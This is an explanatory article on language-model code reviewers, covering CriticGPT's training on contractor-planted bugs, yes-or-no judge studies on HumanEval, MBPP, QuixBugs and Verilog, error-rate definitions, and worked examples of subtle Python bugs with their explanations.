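# Language-model code reviewers that approve subtly buggy programs

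## What a model code reviewer does and how its misses are counted

Code review is the reading of a program, or of a change to one, by somebody other than its author before other people come to depend on it. On most software projects the author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change, and reviewers read its diff, the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. They ask for corrections or they approve, and on approval the change merges into the shared code. Language models now write code faster than people can read it, and teams have begun to hand the reading to language models too. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite telemetry from more than 10,000 developers: in teams that had taken up AI heavily, the time spent on reviewing each pull request rose by 91%. (Two of the three work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts a model reviewer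 in front of every change.)

Model reviewers sometimes approve code that reads well but is wrong. The measured rate of these misses depends on what the reviewer sees, what form its answer takes, and how the experimenter knows that the code is wrong.

### Critics, judges and review agents

A critic reads a task and a program and writes comments that point out faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic that OpenAI trained from a GPT-4 model. CriticGPT takes a question and an answer, such as a request for a Python function and the function that ChatGPT wrote, and produces a critique in which each comment is attached to a quote from the answer. It receives one fairly short stretch of code and no other files, and its critique does not end in a verdict.

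A judge only has to return a verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) give a model a requirement in plain English and a Python function, and ask whether the code meets the requirement. In the simplest version, the model may answer only yes or no; longer versions also ask for an explanation and a corrected program. The model does not run any code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) use much the same set-up and deliberately withhold any reference solution, since a reviewer at work would not have one.

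A review agent checks a change using tools to read, search and run the whole project's code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets a sealed copy of the project, the pull request's title and description, and the diff. The experimenters don't tell it that there is a bug, and they delete all later history from the copy so the agent can't look up the eventual fix. The agent writes its findings to a file and ranks them by severity.

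Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) define the reviewer's task formally in *CR-Bench-v2*. A pull request consists of commits C (the saved steps of the change), the cumulative diff Δ, and metadata M such as the title and author. The reviewer receives the pull request and the code as it was before the change, and returns some number of pairs, each made up of a comment and a concrete repair.

The types overlap in practice. Shen and colleagues equipped Claude models like review agents, with a copy of the Python web framework Django, a command line, and the bug report that the change should resolve. The models had to return "pass" or "fail", as a judge does, plus a list of findings.

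### How wrong code can look right

McAleese and colleagues illustrate a critique with a small security task. The user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses every file outside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer, shortened and with simpler names, comes to this:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
    safe = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
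    if not full.startswith(safe):
        raise PermissionError("outside /safedir")
    return open(full)
```

The function looks careful because it uses `abspath` to turn whatever the user typed into a full path. This defeats a familiar trick, which is to type a path like `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, where the two dots mean "go up one folder". `abspath` turns that into `/etc/passwd`, which does not begin with `/safedir`, so the trick fails. An ordinary file such as `/safedir/notes.txt` opens as it should, so a reviewer who tried those two inputs would see the right result both times.

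Now suppose the machine also has a folder called `/safedir_old`, and somebody asks for `/safedir_old/salaries.txt`. The path is already complete, so `abspath` leaves it alone. `startswith` compares characters and doesn't check where a folder's name ends. The first eight characters are `/safedir`, so it returns true, the function raises no error, and the file opens.

CriticGPT's comment on that line mentions similarly named folders and symbolic links, which are entries in one folder that lead to a file in another. The suggested fix is `os.path.commonpath`, which returns the longest path that two paths share. For the salaries file and `/safedir`, the shared path is only `/`, so a check that requires `/safedir` would reject the file. This fixes the problem with similarly named folders but not the one with symbolic links. `abspath` does not follow symbolic links, so a link inside `/safedir` to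 a file elsewhere would still pass the new check.

### Why a miss matters

Some teams use a model reviewer as a gate, merging a change if the model approves it. If no person checks the change, every wrong program the model approves becomes a fault in the product. Yang and colleagues discuss the extreme case, a "lights-off" software factory in which models both write and review the code with little or no human supervision. Pereira and colleagues conclude from their tests that review agents should assist human reviewers, not gate merges. A gate can also be too strict and delay good changes.

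The other use is in training models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses from a model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Training then adjusts the first model so that its responses score higher with the reward model. A rater who overlooks the folder bug and prefers that answer therefore pushes the model slightly towards writing more code like it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) argues that this becomes more of a concern as models improve, because their remaining mistakes are subtler and harder for raters to spot. OpenAI built CriticGPT to help those raters.

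A critic's errors have different consequences here than in a gate. If it misses a bug, the rater can still find it. If it reports a hallucinated bug, a fault that does not exist, it can lead the rater to mark down correct code. OpenAI reports that raters sometimes made such mistakes.

### What the errors are called

A false acceptance happens when a reviewer approves an incorrect program, and a false rejection happens when it rejects a correct one. The false-acceptance rate is the share of incorrect programs that the reviewer approves, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects.

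Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses, so a reader moving between them can easily mistake a safe reviewer for a dangerous one. For Jin and Chen, and for Crupi and colleagues, a positive is the verdict "correct", so a false positive is buggy code that the reviewer approved. In *CR-Bench*, the predecessor of *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) count a reported bug as a positive, so a false positive is a spurious finding and a false negative is a missed bug. Shen and colleagues avoid the term.

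| Paper | Reviewer misses a real fault | Reviewer objects without cause |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen; Crupi and colleagues | false positive | false negative |
| Pereira and colleagues, *CR-Bench* | false negative | false positive |
| Shen and colleagues | false success | false alarm |

For reviewers that write comments, the usual measure is recall, the share of known bugs that the comments identify. A reviewer can raise its recall by writing more. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. Yang and colleagues therefore report recall within the top k comments, which counts only the known bugs identified in a reviewer's k highest-ranked comments. A bug identified only in the sixth comment counts for k = 10 but not for k = 5. A small k represents a developer who reads only the first few comments.

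*CR-Bench* adds two measures of how much of the output is worth reading. Precision is the share of all comments that identify the known bug. The usefulness rate also counts comments that make another valid point, since pointing out a different real problem is not an error.

To count misses, a person or a model has to judge whether a reviewer's comment describes a known bug. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to make this judgment. Yang and colleagues had three language models vote, and on 40 sampled reviews the votes agreed closely with the researchers' own judgments (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect). For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira and colleagues had three models score the same comments separately. All three gave higher scores to the same reviewers, but the scores themselves differed from model to model, which is a good reason not to compare recall figures from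 different papers directly.

### A silent critic has not approved anything

A judge's false acceptances and a critic's missed bugs need separate counts, because only the judge is asked whether the program is correct. For the path function, a "yes" from the judge is a false acceptance, while a critic's review that comments on the function's name but not on `startswith` is a missed bug.

OpenAI researchers drew this distinction before CriticGPT. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models mainly on summaries of texts in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. The tasks included judging whether a summary had a flaw, yes or no, and writing a critique, which the model had to do even when the summary was perfect. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. In deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without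 help.

The measurements suggested that models had relevant knowledge about flaws that they left out of their critiques, and the researchers saw no clear sign that this gap between the two tasks was smaller in larger models. Code may differ from summaries here, but a model that doesn't mention a bug in its critique might still have answered "no" if asked for a verdict.

A reviewer can also describe the defect but pass the change because it judges the defect minor. The prompt that Shen and colleagues used allows a "fail" only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters, and everything else goes into a feedback field. To look for such cases, the researchers had models search the feedback of all 290 reviews that had accepted a wrong change. They also checked whether the 205 reviews that had rejected one complained about the actual defect, and most did. The rest count as successes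 if the reviewer only has to stop the change, but as misses if it has to find the bug.

### How much of the approved code is wrong

A team that relies on a gate mostly wants to know what share of the approved code is wrong. That share depends on how much of the submitted code is wrong, as well as on the false-acceptance rate.

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A reviewer passes 25% of wrong programs and rejects 30% of correct ones. It reviews two sets of 1,000 programs, one containing 300 wrong programs and the other 600.

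| | 300 of 1,000 wrong | 600 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs approved | 75 | 150 |
| Correct programs approved | 490 | 280 |
| All programs approved | 565 | 430 |
| Share of approved programs that are wrong | 13% | 35% |
| Correct programs rejected | 210 | 120 |

The reviewer is the same in both columns. In general, if *w* is the share of incoming programs that are wrong, *a* the false-acceptance rate and *r* the false-rejection rate, then

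share of approved programs that are wrong = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)).

Shen and colleagues report the complement of this quantity, the share of approved changes that are correct. They set *w* at 16.7%, the share of model-written Django changes that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and then failed a stricter set. With that *w*, about 7% of the changes the illustrative reviewer approves would be wrong.

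Experimenters rarely use such a mix. Jin and Chen pair every correct program with a buggy one, so half of their programs are wrong, as are 55 of the 90 in Shen and colleagues' sample. The share of bad code among the approvals in such a study is therefore a poor guide to what any particular team would see. The two error rates are a better guide if the team's bugs are about as hard to spot as the study's, but that is a big assumption.

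### How anyone knows that a program is wrong

All these rates presuppose that somebody knows which programs are wrong. Researchers have three ways of knowing.

Researchers can plant a bug by deliberately putting a fault into a program, so that they know where it is and can check whether a review comment identifies it. But planted bugs may not resemble natural bugs, which an author introduces by accident. The bugs that people inserted for McAleese and colleagues were harder for humans to catch, and more severe on average, than the bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's code.

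They can run the program against hidden tests, which the reviewer cannot see. This works on natural bugs and in large numbers, but a failed test shows that the program is wrong without describing the fault, so it suits judges better than critics. Tests can also miss bugs because they cover only some inputs, such as the two that the path function handles correctly. *SWE-Proof* (2026) audited changes that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and found that 26.8% failed new tests. Tests can also be too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes in the study by Shen and colleagues, the bug report may not have required what the failing test checks.

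Or they can start from a bug that people later confirmed and fixed in a real project, find the pull request that introduced it, and have the model review that. This covers only the bugs that somebody happened to find, and the search can end at the wrong pull request. The search usually looks for the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023), a study of the standard algorithm for this search, lists the ways it fails. The algorithm can blame a change that only reformatted or reorganised the code, and it has nothing to trace when a fix only adds lines. Yang and colleagues used a language model to remove such errors, then checked 40 of their bugs by hand and confirmed 37.

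Relying on confirmed bugs also makes false rejections hard to count. Each task in *CR-Bench-v2* has one known defect, but the same pull request may contain others that nobody has labelled. When a review agent objects to some other line, it may have hallucinated a bug or found a real one that the developers have not noticed.

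## CriticGPT and bugs planted by hand

In OpenAI's 2024 experiment, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, trained CriticGPT to find them, and compared it with ordinary ChatGPT and with human reviewers. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and model reviewers have become far stronger since. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. Their own reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex, can search a whole project and run its code. CriticGPT's scores are therefore out of date, but the paper is still useful for its detailed account of how people planted the bugs and how that affected the results.

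### How contractors planted a bug

Nearly all of the code came from the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. A contractor then edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, a step the paper calls tampering.

The paper's example of a planted bug uses the Python expression `[ [] ] * n`, which looks like a way to make n empty lists. Here it is in a minimal function, followed by a correct version:

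```python
def make_groups_wrong(n):
    return [ [] ] * n

def make_groups_right(n):
    return [ [] for _ in range(n) ]
```

Both functions return something that prints as n empty lists. In the wrong version, Python creates only one inner list, and multiplying the outer list by n repeats the reference to it, so a name added to the first group appears in every group. The correct version creates a separate list on each pass through the loop. The mistake is easy to overlook because `[0] * n` is a common and safe way to make n zeros. Those positions also share a single zero, but a number can't be changed in place.

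After making the edit, the contractor wrote an explanation of the bug as if they had found it in code review. They then ran a critic on the faulty code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. The researchers replaced this critic twice during the months of data collection, so contractors wrote many bugs to get past ChatGPT and many others to get past an early CriticGPT.

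This rule mainly kept out bugs that the critic almost always found. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it misses at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time therefore still passes the check 27% of the time, and one that it catches half the time passes 88% of the time. OpenAI also did not strictly enforce the rule. Even so, the researchers report that the bugs became noticeably subtler, both for critics and for themselves.

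Finally, the same contractor compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one the contractor's own explanation, which the paper calls the gold critique. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7 on several criteria, including whether it identified the planted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug, and how good it was overall. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but occasionally preferred a model's.

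### Why OpenAI planted bugs at all

Contractors planted bugs by hand, although ChatGPT already made plenty of mistakes and collecting critiques of its ordinary answers would have been simpler. Many of those answers had no severe bug, and critiques of the others were hard to rate. If a critique makes an obscure claim about a library, the rater has to find out whether it is true. If all the critiques miss the same serious bug, the rater may miss it too and prefer the critique with the best style. A contractor who has just planted a bug can at least tell which critiques found it.

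The appendix on annotator agreement supports this argument. Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique had caught a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT answers, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more on tampered code, where they had a description of the planted bug.

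Better models have not removed this difficulty. Maja Trębacz (2025), who worked on CriticGPT and on OpenAI's later reviewer, discussed it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk with the same title as the later paper. She reports that even very experienced engineers struggle to assess a review comment on code they did not write and do not maintain. She had several times dismissed a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's work that it was right.

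### Training the critic

Saunders and colleagues had trained their earlier critics to imitate critiques that people wrote. CriticGPT instead learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, as ChatGPT had. Contractors rated several critiques of each answer, and a reward model learned to predict their overall quality rankings. CriticGPT's developers then adjusted the critic using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much a model changes in each step.

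The planted bugs influence the critic's behaviour through the overall ranking. Contractors had instructions to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. A critique that found the planted bug would usually rank above one that missed it, and the reward model would learn to give such critiques higher scores.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved state of the model, and CriticGPT received less further training. McAleese and colleagues write that the large majority of the training data came from tampering. The token counts in their appendix suggest a more even split, with roughly 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unmodified ones. (These figures come from dividing the total length of the answers and questions by their average length.)

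The researchers also trained critics without any tampered answers, and these did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect that contractors disagreed too often about critiques of unmodified code, which gave the reward model poor data. This comparison is probably the best evidence that planting bugs was worth the effort, but it is weaker because GPT-4 did the rating. The researchers presented no human evaluation of these critics because they did so badly.

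### Searching for longer critiques

A trained critic can still stop too early, after one or two comments. To get longer critiques without filling them with false claims, the researchers added a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS). FSBS relies on the critique format, in which each comment follows a quote from the code.

1. The program inserts the mark that opens a quote, which forces the critic to pick out some part of the code and comment on it. The critic produces four continuations.
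2. The reward model scores the four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quote, and opens a new quote. The critic produces four continuations of each, which makes eight.
4. The program repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds.

The first round yields 4 critiques and each of the other three yields 8, for a total of 28. The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

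`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights`

where `rm_score` is the reward model's score, `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages, and `LENGTH_MODIFIER` sets how much each additional passage is worth.

As a made-up example, suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, while another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a modifier of 0.1 per highlight, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one wins. Length alone should not decide the result, because poor comments should lower a critique's reward-model score by more than their highlights add.

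The researchers tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques averaging two, three, four and five highlights. Unless they say otherwise, they use "CriticGPT" for the trained critic with FSBS at an average of four highlights, and "RL only" for the critic without FSBS.

Higher settings catch more bugs but also produce more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. FSBS lets users choose a setting without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of training data at each setting, which was too expensive. They also ran the same search on ordinary ChatGPT with the critic's reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, but their rate of spurious comments never fell as low as CriticGPT's could, so the search alone does not explain CriticGPT's results.

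For the later reviewer, which comments on engineers' daily work, Trębacz and colleagues wrote the same trade-off as an expected value. A comment should maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where P(correct) and P(incorrect) are the chances that the comment is right or wrong, C_saved is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C_verification is the cost of having a person check it, and C_false alarm is the damage that a wrong one does. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. For automated checks during training they recommend the reverse, because there a missed mistake matters more than a false alarm.

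### Two sets of bugs

OpenAI tested CriticGPT on tampered programs held back from training and on ChatGPT programs with natural bugs. A rater had already given each answer in the second set a low score and pointed out a clear problem in it.

| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the bug | a contractor | ChatGPT |
| Main filter | a critic had to miss the bug at least once in three samples | a human rater had to notice and describe the bug |
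| Difficulty for human reviewers | higher | lower |
| Average severity | higher | lower |
| Similarity to CriticGPT's training data | closer | less close |

For the comparison with people, contractors from the pool that helped to train ChatGPT reviewed the code and wrote critiques without model help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about fifty minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals. They declined 4% of tasks, mostly because the task was broken or not in English. Other contractors then rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

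On the planted bugs, ordinary ChatGPT caught many more than the contractors did, and CriticGPT caught more still, even though the contractors had far more time and better tools than the models. (The paper gives these rates in a chart, not in the text.) The researchers say that some people could surely have beaten the models. They looked through the human critiques and found three main reasons for the gap. In order of importance, the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular library or subject, and some of the bugs were hard.

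The first of these reasons makes the result a bit less impressive, because some of the critics' lead came from writing more. The contractors might have caught more bugs if OpenAI had asked them for at least four comments per program, but they would probably have reported more hallucinated bugs too.

### Which critiques people preferred

Contractors also said which critiques they preferred overall. They chose the models' critiques over the human ones more than 80% of the time on the planted bugs and 63% of the time on the natural bugs.

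OpenAI's two accounts of the study seem to disagree about this last figure. The paper's abstract gives 63% as the rate at which contractors preferred model critiques to human ones. OpenAI, in its announcement, gives 63% as the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct. A table in the paper's appendix lists the two comparisons separately, and the results happen to be almost identical:

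| Comparison on natural bugs | CriticGPT preferred | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against human critiques | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT critiques | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

The intervals are narrower than the 95% intervals that most papers use. A 95% interval for the comparison with people would run from roughly 58% to 67%, still clearly above 50%.

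The paper converts these preferences into Elo scores, a system that chess players use for ratings. If two reviewers have scores R_A and R_B, the estimated chance that a contractor prefers a critique from A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

with a tie counting as half a win. A preference rate of 63% corresponds to a gap of about 90 points, and a rate of 80% to about 240. CriticGPT's advantage over people was thus much smaller on the bugs that ChatGPT really made. That is what one would expect from the way OpenAI built the two sets, since somebody had already found every bug in the natural one.

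A contractor's preference for a critique also doesn't show that it caught more bugs. OpenAI attributes CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT on natural bugs partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, and a contractor could reasonably prefer a critique for that reason even if both found the same fault.

### Training compared with a bigger model

To measure how much training on planted bugs helped, the researchers trained critics of several sizes and compared each with a ChatGPT model of the same size. They measured size by the compute used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and at every size CriticGPT missed fewer than ChatGPT. Extrapolating from the ChatGPT results suggested that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to miss as few bugs as CriticGPT does without the search.

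McAleese and colleagues rightly call this estimate naive, because it extends a trend beyond the models they measured and applies only to planted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search could write less comprehensive critiques than ordinary ChatGPT, so the 30-fold estimate does not carry over to them.

The researchers give two reasons for this weaker performance. Training had made CriticGPT more cautious, so it made fewer false claims but also found fewer real bugs, and the production version of ChatGPT had received significantly more data and compute. CriticGPT caught more natural bugs and made fewer spurious claims than a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to its own. With FSBS added, CriticGPT also outperformed the production version.

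### Hallucinated bugs

CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than ChatGPT but many more than contractors working alone, and the paper describes the absolute rate as still quite high. The rate for contractors who worked with CriticGPT was between those of CriticGPT alone and contractors alone.

In a sample critique from the paper's appendix, CriticGPT found the real security hole in the path function from the previous section. It also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, which it said could "create unintended vulnerabilities or restrictions", although the user had not asked for anything else. Another sample concerns two short functions, written by a person, that encrypt and decrypt a message. CriticGPT correctly flagged that the code throws away the authentication tag, the value that would reveal whether someone had altered the message. It also criticized the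 name under which the code imports its encryption library. The paper says that at least one of the comments on this program is a hallucinated bug but doesn't specify which. The criticism of the name is the more likely candidate, since `Crypto` is the standard import name for that library.

A reader who hasn't used the library could easily believe both comments, because they have the same confident tone and refer to specific lines of code.

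### Do planted bugs resemble natural ones?

Training a critic on planted bugs makes sense only if what it learns transfers to natural ones. There was some transfer, since a critic trained mostly on tampered code did better on natural bugs than a comparable ChatGPT model.

But the improvement on planted bugs only partly transferred to natural ones. In the appendix on generalisation, the researchers plot each model's catch rate on planted bugs against how often its critiques of natural bugs were comprehensive. CriticGPT without the search had gained more on the planted bugs than on the natural ones. The researchers write that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use planted bugs for both training and testing. Contractors plant the kinds of bugs that occur to them, the critic learns to look for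 those, and a test on more bugs from the same contractors won't reveal which other kinds it has stopped looking for.

A critic might also score well by learning to comment wherever the coding style changes, since a contractor's edit could differ in style from the lines around it. To check for such giveaways, the researchers trained discriminators, models that estimate whether code is good or bad, and tested whether they could tell tampered code from untampered code. Small discriminators struggled, which suggests that the edits left no obvious signs. Accuracy rose smoothly with model size, but the test cannot show whether the larger discriminators were detecting the bugs themselves or subtler traces of editing.

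Saunders and colleagues found that models can have knowledge of a flaw that they leave out of a critique. If this were the main limit on CriticGPT, a good discriminator should recognise most of the bad code that the critic catches. The researchers instead found many cases where the critic succeeded and the discriminator failed. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator is not enough to measure a model's knowledge of a program's faults. A verdict and a critique can therefore disagree in either direction, even when they come from closely related models.

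The natural set contains only bugs that a human rater noticed, so it leaves out the bugs that raters miss, which are the ones OpenAI most wanted a critic to catch. The planted bugs are arguably the better test here, because nobody had to find them first. OpenAI partly addressed this gap by running CriticGPT on answers that raters had called flawless, though most of those answers were not about code.

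Every program in both sets had a known bug, so neither set shows how CriticGPT behaves when a program is correct. The rates of hallucinated bugs come from critiques of faulty programs and could be higher or lower on correct ones. Experiments that pair each faulty program with a correct version can measure the difference directly.

The programs were also small, typically a few dozen lines of Python. Tampered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), and 95% were no longer than 660.

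The method also favours bugs that sit in one place, because a contractor makes an edit and describes it, and a critique attaches its comment to a quote. Some of the worst real bugs involve code in several places. For example, one function may return a time in seconds while another, in a different file, expects milliseconds, and each looks fine by itself. OpenAI lists errors spread across many parts of an answer as a problem for future work. Trębacz and colleagues addressed part of this problem with the later reviewer by giving GPT-5 access to the whole project, not just the changed lines, and letting it run code. It then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms.

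## Yes-or-no verdicts on small programs with known faults

Jin and Chen paired each faulty function with a correct one, which CriticGPT's tests did not do, so their experiment also measures how often a judge objects to working code. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Newer models have since surpassed all five.

### The programs and their faults

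The functions come from three public collections of short Python exercises: HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. The HumanEval faults come from *OctoPack* (2023), for which one author planted a bug by hand in each of the 164 solutions. For MBPP, Jin and Chen joined the beginnings of faulty solutions from an existing collection to the remaining lines of the correct ones. QuixBugs already has a faulty and a corrected version of each of its 40 programs.

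*OctoPack* sorts its bugs into six categories, and Jin and Chen applied the same categories to the other two collections.

| Category | What is wrong | Bugs in HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Missing logic | the code leaves out a step it needs | 33 |
| Excess logic | an extra step causes a mistake | 31 |
| Value misuse | a value is wrong | 44 |
| Operator misuse | an operator is wrong, such as `<` for `>` | 25 |
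| Variable misuse | the code uses the wrong variable | 23 |
| Function misuse | the code calls the wrong function | 8 |

The edits are small. One of the "missing logic" bugs is a missing call to `abs`, the Python function that drops a minus sign. The simplified function below has the same bug. It should report whether any two numbers in a list differ by less than a limit.

```python
def any_close(numbers, limit):
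    for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
        for b in numbers[i + 1:]:
            if a - b < limit:        # correct: abs(a - b) < limit
                return True
    return False
```

With the list `[9, 1]` and a limit of 2, the difference is 8 and the function correctly returns false. With `[1, 9]`, the difference is −8, which is below 2, so the function wrongly reports a close pair. The function always returns the right answer for lists in descending order.

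### How many faulty programs the models accepted

Jin and Chen use three prompts. The verdict-only prompt allows just a yes or a no. The explanation prompt also requires a short reason after the verdict. The fix prompt requires an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict is "no".

The table shows how many faulty programs each model accepted with the verdict-only prompt and with the explanation prompt. The counts are calculated from Jin and Chen's percentages.

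| Model | HumanEval (164 faulty programs) | MBPP (533, or 513 for GPT-4o) | QuixBugs (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 → 0 | 19 → 0 | about 4 → 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 → 2 | 35 → 37 | 2 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14 → 12 | 55 → 59 | 9 → 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 → 11 | 19 → 2 | 11 → 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 11 → 24 | 28 → 38 | 16 → 16 |

GPT-4o's four programs are 2.44% of HumanEval, and Mistral's sixteen are 40% of QuixBugs. With only 40 programs, each one moves the rate by 2.5 points, and a 95% interval around Mistral's 40% runs from roughly 26% to 55%. (The 10.9% that Jin and Chen give for GPT-4o on QuixBugs does not match any whole number of programs out of 40.)

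With the verdict-only prompt, all five models accepted a larger share of the faulty programs in QuixBugs than in HumanEval. Jin and Chen labelled every fault but do not report which categories the models accepted most often, so it's hard to tell whether one kind of fault accounts for the difference.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) offers some evidence on why models miss faults. It covers 1,069 cases in which one of 14 models overlooked a known violation, such as an unsafe use of memory. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the cases by cause. In 44% of them, the model had analysed the code but never considered the input or path that triggers the fault. A reviewer who considers only descending lists would miss the bug in `any_close` this way. In another 19% of cases, the model's reasoning was wrong.

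### What asking for an explanation does

On MBPP with the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o accepted 19 faulty programs and rejected 184 correct ones. With the explanation prompt, it accepted no faulty programs but rejected about 380 correct ones. With the fix prompt, it accepted almost no faulty programs but rejected 451 of the 513 correct ones.

GPT-4o accepted fewer of the 513 faulty programs than strictness alone would explain. A judge that rejected 88% of all programs at random would have accepted about 62 of them. GPT-4o's rare approvals were therefore trustworthy, at least on these exercises, but its rejections were unreliable because nearly half of them were of correct code.

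The other models showed a milder form of the same tradeoff. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the fix prompt raised false rejections for every model on every benchmark and usually lowered false acceptances. The explanation prompt had more mixed effects. With it, Mistral accepted more faulty programs on both HumanEval and MBPP but also rejected fewer correct ones, the reverse of the fix prompt's usual effect. The small increases for Claude and Gemini on MBPP could easily be noise.

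Llama on QuixBugs looks like a more serious exception. Its false acceptances fell from 11 to 2 with the explanation prompt, then rose to 12 with the fix prompt. But when Jin and Chen reran the fix prompt as a baseline for a later experiment, Llama accepted only 7 faulty programs. Gemini's false acceptances on MBPP had fallen from 10.3% to 7.7% with the fix prompt, but in the second run they were 11.1%. Differences of a few points between prompts are therefore probably not worth explaining. GPT-4o's jump in false rejections is far too large to dismiss this way, and it appeared in both runs.

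Jin and Chen (2025) had found the same effect a year earlier in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*. They tested only correct programs, and GPT-4o rejected 48% of those in HumanEval with the verdict-only prompt and 89% with the fix prompt. The 2026 figures for the same model and benchmark are 26% and 73%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The earlier paper also tried a prompt that has the model describe what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and then compare the two. With that prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85% of the correct HumanEval programs. Because the test included no faulty programs, we can't tell whether GPT-4o had become more accurate or just more lenient.

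The model gives its verdict before it writes the explanation, so the change in verdict must come from the request for an explanation. Jin and Chen think that asking for explanations and fixes leads a model to assume there is something to fix. They also acknowledge that a longer prompt may suggest a stricter standard of review.

Running the code considerably reduced this trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or failed, they overturned the rejection. GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP fell from 88.7% to 40.0%, while its false acceptances rose only from 0% to 0.4%. Few real code changes come with tests like these, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

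### Newer models, and reasons that come first

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) repeated the paired design with 12 models, most of them newer, and 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Code-writing models had made 97 of the faults by accident, and engineers had planted the other 17. As in Jin and Chen's experiment, the judges could not run anything and at first gave their verdict before their reason.

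| Model | Faulty modules accepted, of 114 | Correct modules rejected, of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 |

Eleven of the twelve models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules. They differed far more in how much correct code they rejected. The best newer models do not seem to have GPT-4o's trade-off between these two kinds of error, since Claude Haiku 5.5 had low rates of both.

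Mahmud then asked for the reason before the verdict and told the models to trace the code step by step. Accuracy rose by 11 to 16 points for three models that normally answer briefly, mostly because they rejected correct code less often. Mahmud also tested each change alone on these models. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by 8 points on average, while asking for a step-by-step trace after the verdict lowered it by about one point.

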